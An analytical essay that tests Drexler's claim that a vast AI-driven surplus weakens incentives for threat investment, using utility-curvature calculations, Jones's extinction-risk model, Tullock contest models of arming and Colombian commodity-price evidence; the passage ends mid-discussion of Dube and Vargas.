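# Does a Vast AI Surplus Make It Less Worthwhile to Invest in Threats?

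## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could multiply what people can produce. If it does, the states and companies that control it will have far more to divide than they hold today, and they will have to settle who gets how much. They can agree on a division, or they can first spend on a stronger bargaining position (weapons, a faster AI programme, some means of hurting the other side) and then negotiate.

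Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London (Drexler 2018) that the vast wealth AI could produce weakens the case for fighting over it. He reasoned that a party that will be immensely rich under a fair division has little to gain from unfairly taking somewhat more, and a great deal to lose if the attempt goes wrong. Whether he is right depends on what the parties want, what extra spending would buy them, and how the other side would respond. A loose statement of the argument confuses these questions, so it helps to define some terms first.

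### Terms and a running example

In a simple example, two parties, A and B, each hold one unit of resources. AI multiplies the total by an *enlargement factor*, G, so two units become 2G. The *surplus* is what the parties can have together beyond the two units they hold now. An equal split gives each party G units, which is G times what it holds now. A 90/10 split gives A 1.8G and B 0.2G. The *extra share* that a greedy party wants is the increase from half of the total to 90 percent. The units can stand for money, energy or computing power. The example treats them as a single resource that the parties can divide in any proportion, which makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is because real prizes are harder to divide.

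A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement; bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point. In the simplest case, each party keeps its one unit. The fallback matters even if nobody resorts to it, because a party will refuse any deal that gives it less than its fallback.

*Threat investment* is spending that improves a party's own fallback, or worsens the other side's, in order to win a larger share. The term covers more than threats in the ordinary sense. *Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 essay by Drexler, borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises punishment if the other side does not meet a demand, and a warning, which points to harm that would follow anyway. A state that builds missiles for leverage has made a threat investment even if it never mentions them. The same missiles could serve only to deter an attack, though, and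 an outsider may be unable to tell which purpose the state had in mind.

*Utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party, as that party judges it. Unlike a count of resources, it allows a certain result to be compared with a gamble. *Diminishing marginal utility* means that each added unit of resources is worth less to a party the more it already has, as a second house usually adds less to a family's life than the first. The *sure gain* is the increase in a party's utility when it goes from the one unit of resources it has now to the G units it would have under an equal split. It is sure only in the sense that the party can get it by agreeing to the split, and AI may still bring risks of its own.

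A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. An equal split of a larger total is a Pareto improvement on the present. So is a 90/10 split in A's favor, if B's tenth is more than the one unit B began with. But moving from the equal split to the 90/10 split is never a Pareto improvement, because B loses whatever A gains. Growth therefore creates many divisions that both parties prefer to the present, but they remain just as opposed about which one to choose.

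### Drexler's argument, step by step

The talk and a 2024 essay under the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, make essentially the same case. ("Paretotopian" is Drexler's coinage for futures that nearly everybody would strongly prefer to the present.) Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Advanced AI can enlarge the total enormously, and can do so within the span of a single decision.
2. A party's utility flattens as its holdings grow.
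3. An equal split of the enlarged total therefore already secures most of the benefit that a party could get from any split.
4. An attempt to grab much more invites conflict, and with it the risk of losing what an agreement would have secured.
5. The parties see all this before they commit themselves.

If the premises hold, each party does best to aim for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

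The essay compares three cases to show what the first premise contributes. When the total is fixed, one party's gain is the other's loss. When it grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 percent still leaves the other worse off than it began, so the incentives to grab and to resist remain strong. When it grows a thousandfold, even a party left with a tenth ends up far better off than it began. Nothing in ordinary economic life resembles the third case. World growth has been about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate decision-makers rarely look ahead to a total many times larger than the present one.

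For the second premise, the essay uses logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of holdings adds the same amount of utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The essay also says that some desires level off faster than this because people can satisfy them completely, and that information goods give the parties less to fight over because one party can use them without leaving less for anyone else.

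In a footnote, Drexler concedes that the logarithm values all doublings equally, though most people would care far more about doubling an income of 100,000 dollars than about doubling a windfall of 100 million. Under the formula alone, the extra share is therefore worth as much to A after a thousandfold expansion as after a tenfold one. Its value shrinks only relative to the sure gain, when A compares the two from its current position of one unit. The argument therefore requires that decision-makers face what is in effect one large step, because a series of small steps would not have the same effect.

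His later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, repeats the conditions (logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains, a single large move) and then claims that under them the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes. Taken literally, that is too strong, because logarithmic utility supports only the relative claim. The absolute worth of the extra share falls only if utility flattens faster than a logarithm.

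The fourth premise is the least worked out. In the talk, Drexler states it as "greed brings risk" and concludes that, given this risk, the gain from trying to take everything is negative. He doesn't estimate how likely a fight is or explain why B would fight instead of settling for a tenth, which would leave it far better off than it is now. The essay lists global destruction as one possible cost of conflict. An outcome like this, which destroys every party's stake, is a *catastrophe*, and a small chance of one could matter more than a large chance of an ordinary defeat.

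Much of the talk concerns the fifth premise. Drexler thought in 2018 that serious policy discussion excluded expansion on this scale, and that there was no overlap between the technologies people found credible and the ones that physics and engineering make realistic. He proposed that unofficial groups draft agreements and work through scenarios early, so that when AI began to visibly transform the economy, each government would know that the others also saw the advantage of sharing. This matters because a government that understands the argument may still arm if it expects its rival not to understand it. Drexler also applies the argument to military spending here, saying that with the groundwork done, carrying on with arms races as usual would look "really stupid".

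*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long technical report that appeared between the talk and the essay, mainly argues that highly capable AI can take the form of many task-focused services instead of a single agent with aims of its own. None of its forty section titles concerns the division of a larger total, but a section on world stability does discuss security. There Drexler imagines well-resourced defensive systems, which designers test in advance against simulated attackers and deploy before any threat appears, with surveillance and physical protection to keep hostile actors in check. Near its end, the section leaves open how the perceived interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough" to bring this about. The talk's resource argument can be read as one answer to that question.

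### The limits Drexler names

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges at the start that a model of resources captures only one side of human conflict. Religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have long driven conflict independently, and the essay grants that the effects of resource competition would persist even if the competition ended. It also sets aside the upheaval that any great technological change would bring. Three further limits bear more directly on the incentive to grab resources.

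Some goods are positional, meaning that their value lies in having more of them, or better ones, than other people. Rank is the obvious example, since no amount of growth can give everyone a higher rank. Drexler thinks abundance softens the problem somewhat, because very unequal wealth becomes compatible with a high standard of living for all. In the talk's example, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft. This prospect should reassure people who want a good life much more than people who want to be first.

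The essay is blunter about power over others, saying that the value people place on it "remains problematic". It ties this to security and makes the bold claim that defence can be made stable even when resources are very unequal, so that one party's wealth need not endanger another. The essay calls this claim central to the whole prospect but does not argue for it at length.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the distinction more sharply: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Security remains a problem because of the *security dilemma*, in which each side arms to protect itself, the other side sees preparations for an attack, and both end up in an arms race that neither wanted. A party that wants only its equal share may still arm to keep it. Diminishing marginal utility does not discourage such spending, and an equal share of a vast total gives each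 party more to protect. The retrospective therefore calls for defences that actually defend and for ways to verify that nobody is preparing to strike. It claims only that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", a much more modest claim than the talk's remark that in a future of great abundance "fighting over something is worthless".

### The cornucopia passage

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) think along similar lines to Drexler in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They suppose for the sake of argument that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century, and ask how this should change policy for people with very different values. Under the heading "Cornucopia", they observe that a small fraction of a huge economy could nearly satisfy many values with diminishing returns.

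Their main example is a basic income of 40,000 dollars a year for every person alive, together with futuristic health care and other services, at a cost of 5 percent of world output. They estimate that this would require the world economy to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. They then consider a state so rich that spending 0.1 percent of its output on foreign aid would give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life. In an extreme case, it might hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as it gave something. A third example concerns a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. This planner permits factory farming at modest levels of wealth but restricts it at extravagant levels, because even a faint concern for animals is then enough to justify the cost.

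Bostrom and colleagues call the disposition they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It applies to weaker values only if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them, they face no direct opposition, and they compete with stronger values only because resources are scarce. A value that consists in ruling over someone else fails the second condition.

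The passage supports Drexler's second premise, that many wants level off, and makes it more concrete than a logarithm does, but it does not support his conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues are explaining why generosity becomes cheap and what it would be good for the rich to do. A world in which one state owns nearly everything and spends a thousandth of it on everybody else would pass their test of epsilon-magnanimity, though they say they have other reasons to dislike such a world. If generosity is cheap, A needs to give up little to make B comfortable, but we still don't know how much A would spend to be the party that gives.

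### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Abundance might make agreement attractive, and it might also lower the return on threats. These are separate claims, and the first can be true when the second is false. They are easy to read as one claim because the footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* combines them in a single sentence, where the value of a greater share falls while the shared interest in achieving the gains rises.

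The first claim compares a deal with no deal. If A gets G units by agreeing and one unit by refusing, then the larger G is, the more A wants some agreement. There is little reason to doubt this claim. Bostrom and colleagues reach a version of it with a different argument. They argue that because nobody yet knows who will build such an AI, and most people would prefer a secure fortune to a small chance at an enormous one, nearly everyone would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the winnings.

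The second claim compares the deal A gets if it spends on its fallback before the negotiation with the deal it gets if it does not. A's eagerness for a deal does not settle this comparison, because investing in threats is often a way to get a better deal rather than to avoid one. For example, two heirs to a large estate may both want it settled by the end of the month, and each may still hire an expensive lawyer. It would be odd to expect them to hire cheaper lawyers because the estate turned out to be bigger than they had thought.

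The example of the heirs does not refute the second claim, which is the one at issue here. An heir who is about to have more money than they could ever use might stop caring about the lawyer. Whether they would depends on how quickly extra money loses value to them and how much more of the estate a better lawyer would win.

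## How much a larger share is worth as the surplus grows

An heir might stop caring about a better lawyer once the estate is large enough, and we can use a utility formula to calculate how large that is. In the running example, A can have G units by agreeing to an equal split, or it can try for 1.8G. The figures for A and B below are calculated from that example to illustrate the argument, and they do not measure what any real government or company wants.

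### Logarithmic utility

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adopts logarithmic utility "for illustrative purposes". On this assumption, c units of resources give A a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. The extra share then adds

ln(1.8G) − ln(G) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

G cancels out, so the figure is the same whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. Likewise, B loses ln 5, or about 1.61, by dropping from half of the total to a tenth, whatever the value of G.

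The sure gain, however, grows with the surplus. It equals ln G, so A has 0.41 to lose when G is 1.5 and 6.9 when G is 1000. The extra share is worth the same to A in both cases. That value is almost one and a half times the sure gain in the first case and less than a tenth of it in the second.

If trying for the extra share reduced A's utility by a fixed amount and put nothing else at risk, it would be as worthwhile at G = 1000 as at G = 1.5. The sure gain affects A's decision only if A might lose it by trying.

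### The break-even risk

Suppose, then, that A's attempt either succeeds, giving it 1.8G, or fails. The *break-even risk* is the chance of failure, p, at which A is indifferent between the attempt and the equal split:

(1 − p) × u(1.8G) + p × u(failure) = u(G).

Solving for p gives

p = E / (S + E + L),

where E is the utility that the extra share adds, S is the sure gain, and L is the loss of utility in going from present holdings to whatever A has after a failure. The denominator is the whole distance from failure to success. If failure simply returns A to its one unit, L is zero. With logarithmic utility, p is then 0.59 / (0.41 + 0.59), or 59 percent, when the total grows by half. When it grows a thousandfold, p is 0.59 / (6.91 + 0.59), or 7.8 percent.

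Utility might also flatten more slowly or more quickly than a logarithm. Economists usually model this using a family of formulas with one adjustable number, the *curvature* γ (gamma). Marginal utility in this family is c to the power −γ, where c is holdings. At γ = 0 marginal utility never falls, so utility is linear. At γ = 1, the logarithmic case, it halves whenever holdings double, and at γ = 2 it falls to a quarter. The table gives A's break-even risk when failure returns A to one unit.

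| Curvature (γ) | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 71% | 47% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 33% | 26% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 59% | 20% | 7.8% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 47% | 4.7% | 0.04% |

When the total grows by only half, the curvature of A's utility makes little difference, and every version of A would gamble at roughly even odds. When the total grows a thousandfold, the version with linear utility would still accept a 44 percent chance of failure, but the version with γ = 2 would refuse a one in two thousand chance of failure.

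The gap arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and the utility of A's present holdings set at zero, the formula becomes 1 − 1/c, which stays below 1 however large c gets. An equal split of the thousandfold total already brings A to 0.999, and the extra share adds less than half of the remaining 0.001.

If utility has no ceiling, a growing surplus lowers the break-even risk much less. When γ is below 1, the extra share becomes more valuable as the total grows, so it keeps pace with the sure gain. The break-even risk then never falls below 44 percent for linear utility or 25 percent for γ = 0.5, however large the surplus. In the borderline case, logarithmic utility, the break-even risk does fall towards zero, but so slowly that the total would have to grow by a factor of about 10 to the power 25 before A refused a one percent risk. A party with logarithmic utility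 would accept a one-in-thirteen chance of losing a thousandfold improvement in its fortunes. Drexler's own formula therefore gives his argument rather weak support.

Every figure in the table falls if failure would leave A worse off than it is today. If A would end up with a tenth of its present unit, the logarithmic party's break-even risk would fall from 59 to 18 percent at G = 1.5, and from 7.8 to 6.0 percent at G = 1000. With γ = 2, it would fall from 47 to 3.1 percent at G = 1.5, and from 0.04 to 0.004 percent at G = 1000. The logarithmic party becomes more cautious mainly when growth is small. Fear of ruin would restrain that party even with hardly any surplus, so the surplus doesn't explain all of its restraint.

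Failure can also be milder than a return to the present. Suppose a failed attempt leads to a dispute that destroys half of the enlarged total, after which the parties divide the rest equally. A then has 0.5G. (L is now negative, but the formula still works.) The break-even risk is 46 percent for the logarithmic party and 31 percent for the party with γ = 2, at every G. The argument therefore requires both a large surplus and a failed grab that would lose A most of it. If A would lose only a fixed fraction, a rich party would accept as much risk as a poor one, although with γ = 2 so little utility is at stake either way that A might not bother.

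### One large step or many small ones

Drexler partly recognizes this difficulty in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he criticizes "context-independent utility functions" for treating doubling an income the same as doubling a windfall a thousand times as large. He suggests that people care less about doubling the windfall because they judge both from their current position.

A simpler explanation is that people's utility flattens faster than a logarithm. With γ = 2, the first doubling is worth a thousand times as much as the second, from any standpoint. If this explains the preference, Drexler could drop the logarithm and put A in the bottom row of the table, where his conclusion is much stronger. He prefers to say that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it, which raises the question of what happens when that situation changes.

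Suppose the thousandfold growth arrives as ten successive doublings, and the parties divide the proceeds of each one separately. In every round, A can double its holdings by agreeing or try for 90 percent of the new total. If A loses only that round's growth when the attempt fails, it ends up with half of what it would have had by agreeing. The break-even risks are therefore 46 percent for the logarithmic party and 31 percent for the party with γ = 2 in every round. The thousandfold total doesn't affect these figures because A considers only the next doubling. At the 3.5 percent annual growth that Drexler gives as the historical norm, a logarithmic party that looked only one year ahead would accept a 94 percent risk of losing the year's growth.

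The appeal to the starting point fails this test, and Drexler effectively concedes this by requiring a single large decision. The conclusion can still hold, though, if a failure would wipe out the earlier gains. If a failure in the tenth round meant a war that returned A to its original one unit, the break-even risks would again be 7.8 percent and 0.04 percent, just as if the growth had come all at once. Drexler is right that a series of small decisions can differ from one large decision, but the difference comes from what a failure could still destroy. Parties that expect to keep their earlier gains through a dispute have little reason to fear one.

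The argument has another problem if abundance is only probable. Suppose A must decide on its attempt beforehand, with a 90 percent chance that the total will grow a thousandfold and a 10 percent chance that it will grow by only half. This uncertainty raises the logarithmic party's break-even risk only slightly, from 7.8 to 8.6 percent, but with γ = 2 the break-even risk rises from 0.04 to 3.1 percent, about seventy times as high. If the chance of abundance is 50 percent, the break-even risk is 18 percent with γ = 2 and 14 percent with logarithmic utility, so the party whose wants level off faster is now willing to accept more risk.

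The ceiling explains this seemingly odd result. A party with γ = 2 has almost no use for the extra share in the abundant future, so nearly all of the attempt's value comes from the disappointing future, where the extra share is considerably useful. Such a party treats a larger share as insurance in case the promised wealth never arrives. Preparing governments in advance, as Drexler proposes, would therefore have to make them nearly certain of abundance, not just aware that it is possible.

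### Jones's model of growth and extinction

So far, failure has meant losing resources. If it can also mean death, the formula doesn't match how people behave when γ is 1 or more. Having nothing then has a utility of minus infinity, so A would refuse even the smallest risk of death, but real people take small risks with their lives all the time. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a version of the formula that avoids this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

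In Jones's gamble, a planner acting for everyone risks what people already have to obtain the surplus, whereas A can get half of the surplus by agreeing and risks that half for more. Still, both choices depend on the same flattening of utility.

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ per year. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility formula so that being alive is worth something. The planner should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, rises to g/δ. Jones estimates that this multiple is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly 250,000 dollars and a person consumes about 40,000 dollars a year.

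With growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so the planner continues until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, that value rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of e, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a cumulative risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, and the planner never starts at any of the curvatures Jones tries. Jones says his values for the annual risk are "completely made up".

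His second model does not require them. Adopting the AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of a singularity. He also considers a case in which AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

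| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Because utility has a ceiling when γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does. With logarithmic utility or anything less curved, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

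We can put A on the same scale by asking what chance of its own death it would accept for the extra share, leaving aside how a race between the parties might produce such a risk. With logarithmic utility, A would accept an 8.4 percent chance when the total grows by half and a 4.4 percent chance when it grows a thousandfold. With γ = 2, the figure falls from 4.5 percent to 0.006 percent. A thousandfold surplus therefore only about halves the risk a party with logarithmic utility would accept, which is little reassurance if A's failure would also kill everyone else.

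Longer lives change Jones's results so much because extra years of life keep adding value after extra consumption has almost stopped doing so. Jones describes the extra years as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Lowering the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, widens the difference. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a model that counts only the expected years of life of people now alive. If very advanced AI would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen their lives on average at any risk of universal death below 97 percent.

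Jones and Bostrom compare having the AI with not having it, while A compares two ways of dividing what the AI produces, so these numbers don't show that the prospect of long life makes a grab for resources more attractive. Medical knowledge can serve both parties at once. If an equal split already brings longer lives, those extra years add to A's sure gain and make A more cautious. They would encourage a grab only if the treatments were so expensive that a larger share bought more years. In that case, a party that counted only years of life, and expected 700 years from an equal split, 1,400 from the 90/10 split and 40 after a failure, would accept a 51 percent risk of failing.

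Jones leaves out safety work and the option of waiting for it to succeed. He also assumes that any AI catastrophe happens at the start. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) drops this assumption and lets an AI with good initial aims become dangerous later, so surviving the AI's arrival no longer guarantees the gains.

### Estimates of curvature

The case for restraint is weak at γ = 1 and very strong at γ = 2, so it matters which value describes real people. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) used four methods to estimate it, including inferences from income tax schedules and insurance purchases. Their central estimate for the United Kingdom is 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. At γ = 1.5, A's break-even risk in the thousandfold case would be 0.8 percent.

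Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, gathered 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how strongly people avoid risk to their consumption. They found that published estimates are too high because journals and researchers favour some results over others. After correcting for this, they found that the average estimate was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. If A's risk aversion matches the economics average, A would accept a 7.8 percent risk in the thousandfold case, but at even the lowest finance figure it would accept almost none.

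Curvature also depends on the kind of choice. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports a survey of hypothetical choices in which median curvature ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. It was highest for choices about giving to others, followed by risk, inequality, and whether to spend now or later. Since A faces a gamble, the answers about risk seem the most relevant. But those answers varied widely between people, and a person's attitude to risk only modestly predicted their attitude to inequality. We have no grounds for assuming that A and B have the same γ.

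A larger problem is that the formula has to be extrapolated a thousandfold. It assumes that utility flattens at the same rate between a thousand units and two thousand as between one and two. Nobody has watched a society make choices across such a range, and there is a specific reason to think the formula would be misleading.

The economist Philip Trammell, in the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find, correctly, that the utility people get from horses approaches a ceiling as they acquire more. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, because new kinds of goods have raised the ceiling on utility. In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over all the goods that exist, and marginal utility stays the same if their total consumption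 and the range of goods both double.

New goods can change A's position a good deal. If γ = 2 and A's holdings grow a thousandfold while the range of goods grows 32-fold, Trammell's formula implies that the extra share would be worth about as much to A as it is today, instead of a thousandth as much. The sure gain would also be larger, because the ceiling has risen, so A would still not gamble freely. But its break-even risk could be as high as 1.4 percent, compared with 0.04 percent without new goods. In the abstract of a related paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that models without new products overstate how far growth will lead people to give up consumption for other things. Drexler's parties make a similar trade when they give up a chance at more resources for safety.

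Trammell, who calls his thoughts preliminary, finds it plausible that rich societies are already close to the ceiling for the goods they have. If AI mostly supplied more of those goods, the bottom row of the table would describe such a society fairly well. If it instead supplied things nobody has yet thought of wanting, today's estimates of γ would understate how much people will want a larger share.

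Even if we knew γ exactly for households, we still wouldn't know it for the parties to the bargain. A government that spent its whole share on its citizens' private consumption might have the same γ as they do. But a government that wanted to build as much as possible, for as long as possible, could have a γ close to zero, so the top row would apply.

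## Whether a larger prize leads to more arming

The break-even risks above took A's chance of failure as given. But A can lower that chance by spending more, and B can raise it the same way, so the effect of A's spending depends on B's. Economists study this with *contest models*, in which each side's share of a prize, or its chance of winning the whole prize, depends on its spending relative to the other side's. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives weapons, bribes to judges and hiring lawyers as examples of such spending, so the two heirs with their expensive lawyers are also in a contest.

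### Tullock's contest

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to describe people bidding for a political favour. Two parties want a prize worth V. A spends a, B spends b, and neither gets its money back. A wins with probability a/(a + b), so if it spends twice as much as B, it has two chances in three. On average A gains

V × a/(a + b) − a.

A little more spending raises A's chance of winning at a rate of b/(a + b)² per unit. A should therefore keep spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

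V × b/(a + b)² = 1.

B's condition is the same with a and b swapped, so the two parties spend equal amounts. Setting b = a gives V/(4a) = 1, so a = V/4.

Each party spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it before either has won. Each has an even chance of winning, the same as if they had spent nothing and tossed a coin. But neither can safely stop alone, because a party that spends nothing loses to a rival that spends even a penny.

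The quarter depends on how sharply the odds respond to spending. If doubling one's arms more than doubles one's odds, as it might when a small military lead is decisive, both parties spend more, and in an extreme case their combined spending equals the entire prize. Spending is still proportional to the prize, so a prize a thousand times as large leads to a thousand times as much spending. This is the opposite of what Drexler's argument predicts, but Tullock's model assumes that the parties have linear utility.

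### Arming when marginal utility falls

Most contest models assume a prize that goes undivided to a single winner. The economist Dickson and co-authors point out that this is often unrealistic, and that a contest can instead give each party a share that depends on its spending. In the running example the prize is divisible, so let a/(a + b) now be A's share of V. Suppose also that each unit of arms costs A an amount c of present utility, because it has to give up something else today. A then wants to maximize

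u(V × a/(a + b)) − c × a.

As before, another unit of arms brings A a further V × b/(a + b)² units of resources. What these are worth depends on how much A already has. With curvature γ, marginal utility is holdings to the power −γ, and in equilibrium the parties arm equally and hold V/2 each. A therefore stops arming when

(V/2)^(−γ) × V/(4a) = c,

and solving for a gives

a = 2^γ × V^(1−γ) / (4c).

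In this formula, a larger prize makes arms more productive, because each extra percentage point of the total contains more resources, but it also makes those resources less valuable to a party that already has plenty. Arming rises with the prize when γ is below 1, because the first effect is stronger, and falls when γ is above 1. In the logarithmic case, where γ equals 1, the two effects cancel exactly and the size of the prize doesn't change arming.

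In the running example V is 2G, and the formula simplifies to a = G^(1−γ)/(2c). If G grows a thousandfold, arming is multiplied by 1000 when utility is linear (γ = 0) and by about 32 when γ is 0.5. Arming doesn't change when γ is 1. It is divided by about 32 when γ is 1.5 and by 1000 when γ is 2.

So the logarithmic utility that Drexler uses doesn't yield his conclusion here. A party with logarithmic utility spends as much on arms before a thousandfold expansion as it would with no expansion, although that spending becomes tiny relative to the total. For arming to fall, utility must level off faster than a logarithm. The British estimate of 1.5 would be enough, but the corrected average of 1 from the economics literature would not.

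AI may also make weapons cheaper, which would lower c. In this model, cheaper weapons lead to more weapons but don't change the total utility that A gives up for them, c × a.

The parties' utility functions may also differ in curvature. Suppose A has logarithmic utility, B has γ = 2, and arms cost them the same. A ends up with about 54 percent of the total when it grows by half, and 92 percent when it grows a thousandfold. In the second case, B has little use for more than the 150 units it still gets, so it barely arms, and A needs few arms to outdo it. Total arming is about a tenth of what it was in the first case. Drexler would be right that abundance discourages arming, but the result would be close to the 90/10 split he expected the parties to avoid.

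### What the loser gets, and whether peace is possible

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both parties' holdings grow with the surplus. Suppose the contest has a winner and a loser, and each party's chance of winning is its share of the arms. Tullock's calculation then applies with the prize measured in utility, so each party's arming equals the difference in utility between winning and losing, divided by 4c. If the winner gets 90 percent of the total and the loser 10 percent, this difference changes with G as before, and a larger surplus discourages arming when γ is above 1.

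But if the loser keeps only the one unit it started with and the winner takes everything else, a larger surplus increases arming at every curvature. Raising G from 1.5 to 1000 multiplies arming by 11 for parties with logarithmic utility and doubles it for parties with γ = 2. Even a party whose wants level off quickly would much rather have 1,999 units than one. Diminishing marginal utility does little to restrain a party that fears being shut out, though it does restrain one that is choosing between a great deal and even more. If the parties see a contest over AI leadership this way, a larger surplus gives them more reason to arm.

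Tullock's model is also somewhat biased towards arming. Each side's share depends on the ratio of the two stocks of arms, so if neither side has any weapons, the first to acquire a rifle captures the whole prize. Complete disarmament is therefore never stable. In other models, each side's share depends on the difference between the stocks. A side with one rifle against none then gets slightly more than half the prize, and disarmament is stable if the rifle costs more than the extra resources are worth.

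If shares follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the first unit of arms is worth (k/4) × V × (V/2)^(−γ) to an unarmed party facing an unarmed rival, where k measures how much a difference in arms matters. This value again varies with V^(1−γ), so a large enough surplus makes disarmament stable when γ is above 1. When γ is below 1, a large enough surplus makes arming worthwhile even if both parties would have stayed disarmed over a smaller one. The choice of model affects whether arming shrinks or stops, but the dividing line is still logarithmic utility (γ = 1).

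### Who pays for the arms

So far, each unit of arms has reduced present utility by a fixed amount, c. That makes sense only if the parties spend a small part of what they have, since a party with one unit can't spend 500. Suppose instead that each party buys arms out of its present unit, consumes the rest now, and cares equally about the present and the future. Each additional unit of arms then reduces present utility by more than the last, because less is left to consume. The table gives the share of its present holdings that each party would spend on arms.

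| Curvature (γ) | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 77% | 99.6% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 4.6% | 0.05% |

The percentages are high because arms alone decide the division in this model, with no role for law, custom or third parties. The change across each row matters more than the levels. With γ = 2, the prospect of a thousandfold surplus reduces military spending from a fifth of present holdings to almost nothing, while with linear utility it leads both parties to spend everything they have.

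The pattern disappears if the parties pay for their arms out of the surplus. A then maximizes u(V × a/(a + b) − a). Nothing in the brackets is uncertain, so A makes that amount as large as it can, whatever the shape of its utility. The amount is Tullock's original payoff, so each party again spends a quarter of the total for every V. The result is the same if the parties set aside resources for arms first and divide only what remains.

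A party with γ = 2 still arms, even though it has almost no use for a larger share of a thousandfold total, because it has almost no use for the resources it spends on arms either. As its utility function flattens, the gain from arming and the utility lost by spending on arms shrink together. Each party ends up with 500 units instead of 1,000, which wastes hundreds of times what it owns today but hardly reduces its utility.

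Diminishing marginal utility therefore discourages arming only when the people who pay for it are still relatively poor. Drexler's argument has some force for a government that builds up its military before AI has enriched anyone, because the money must come from present taxpayers. Once the surplus starts to arrive, the argument loses its force because the government can pay for weapons out of the surplus. This can happen even earlier if a government or company can borrow against its expected share, since it can then arm now and repay the debt when it is richer.

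The people who decide on arms also may not be the people who pay for them. If a ruler counts only a tenth of the cost to taxpayers, c is a tenth as large in the ruler's calculation, and the fixed-cost formula gives ten times as many arms. With γ = 1.5, the total would have to grow a hundredfold to bring arming back to its original level.

### Oil and coffee in Colombia

Nobody has observed a thousandfold surplus, but researchers can study the effect of a larger prize on a much smaller scale by using changes in world commodity prices. When the price of oil doubles, an oil-producing district becomes a richer prize, usually for reasons unrelated to the district. Researchers can then compare violence there with violence in districts that produce no oil. They generally measure attacks and deaths rather than spending on arms, so a heavily armed standoff could look like peace in their data.

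Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, distinguish two opposing effects of such windfalls. The *rapacity effect* is that a rise in income that armed groups can seize increases the gains from violence. The *opportunity cost effect* is that a rise in wages makes peaceful work more attractive and recruits harder to find. A boom leads to more violence if the rapacity effect is stronger.

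In their model, workers choose between ordinary jobs and a predatory sector that steals part of what everyone else produces. Workers move between the two until both pay equally well. If the price of a labour-intensive crop rises, wages rise faster than the wealth available to steal, and some predators go back to farming. If the price of oil rises, most of the gain goes to the owners of capital, so predation becomes more profitable relative to ordinary work.

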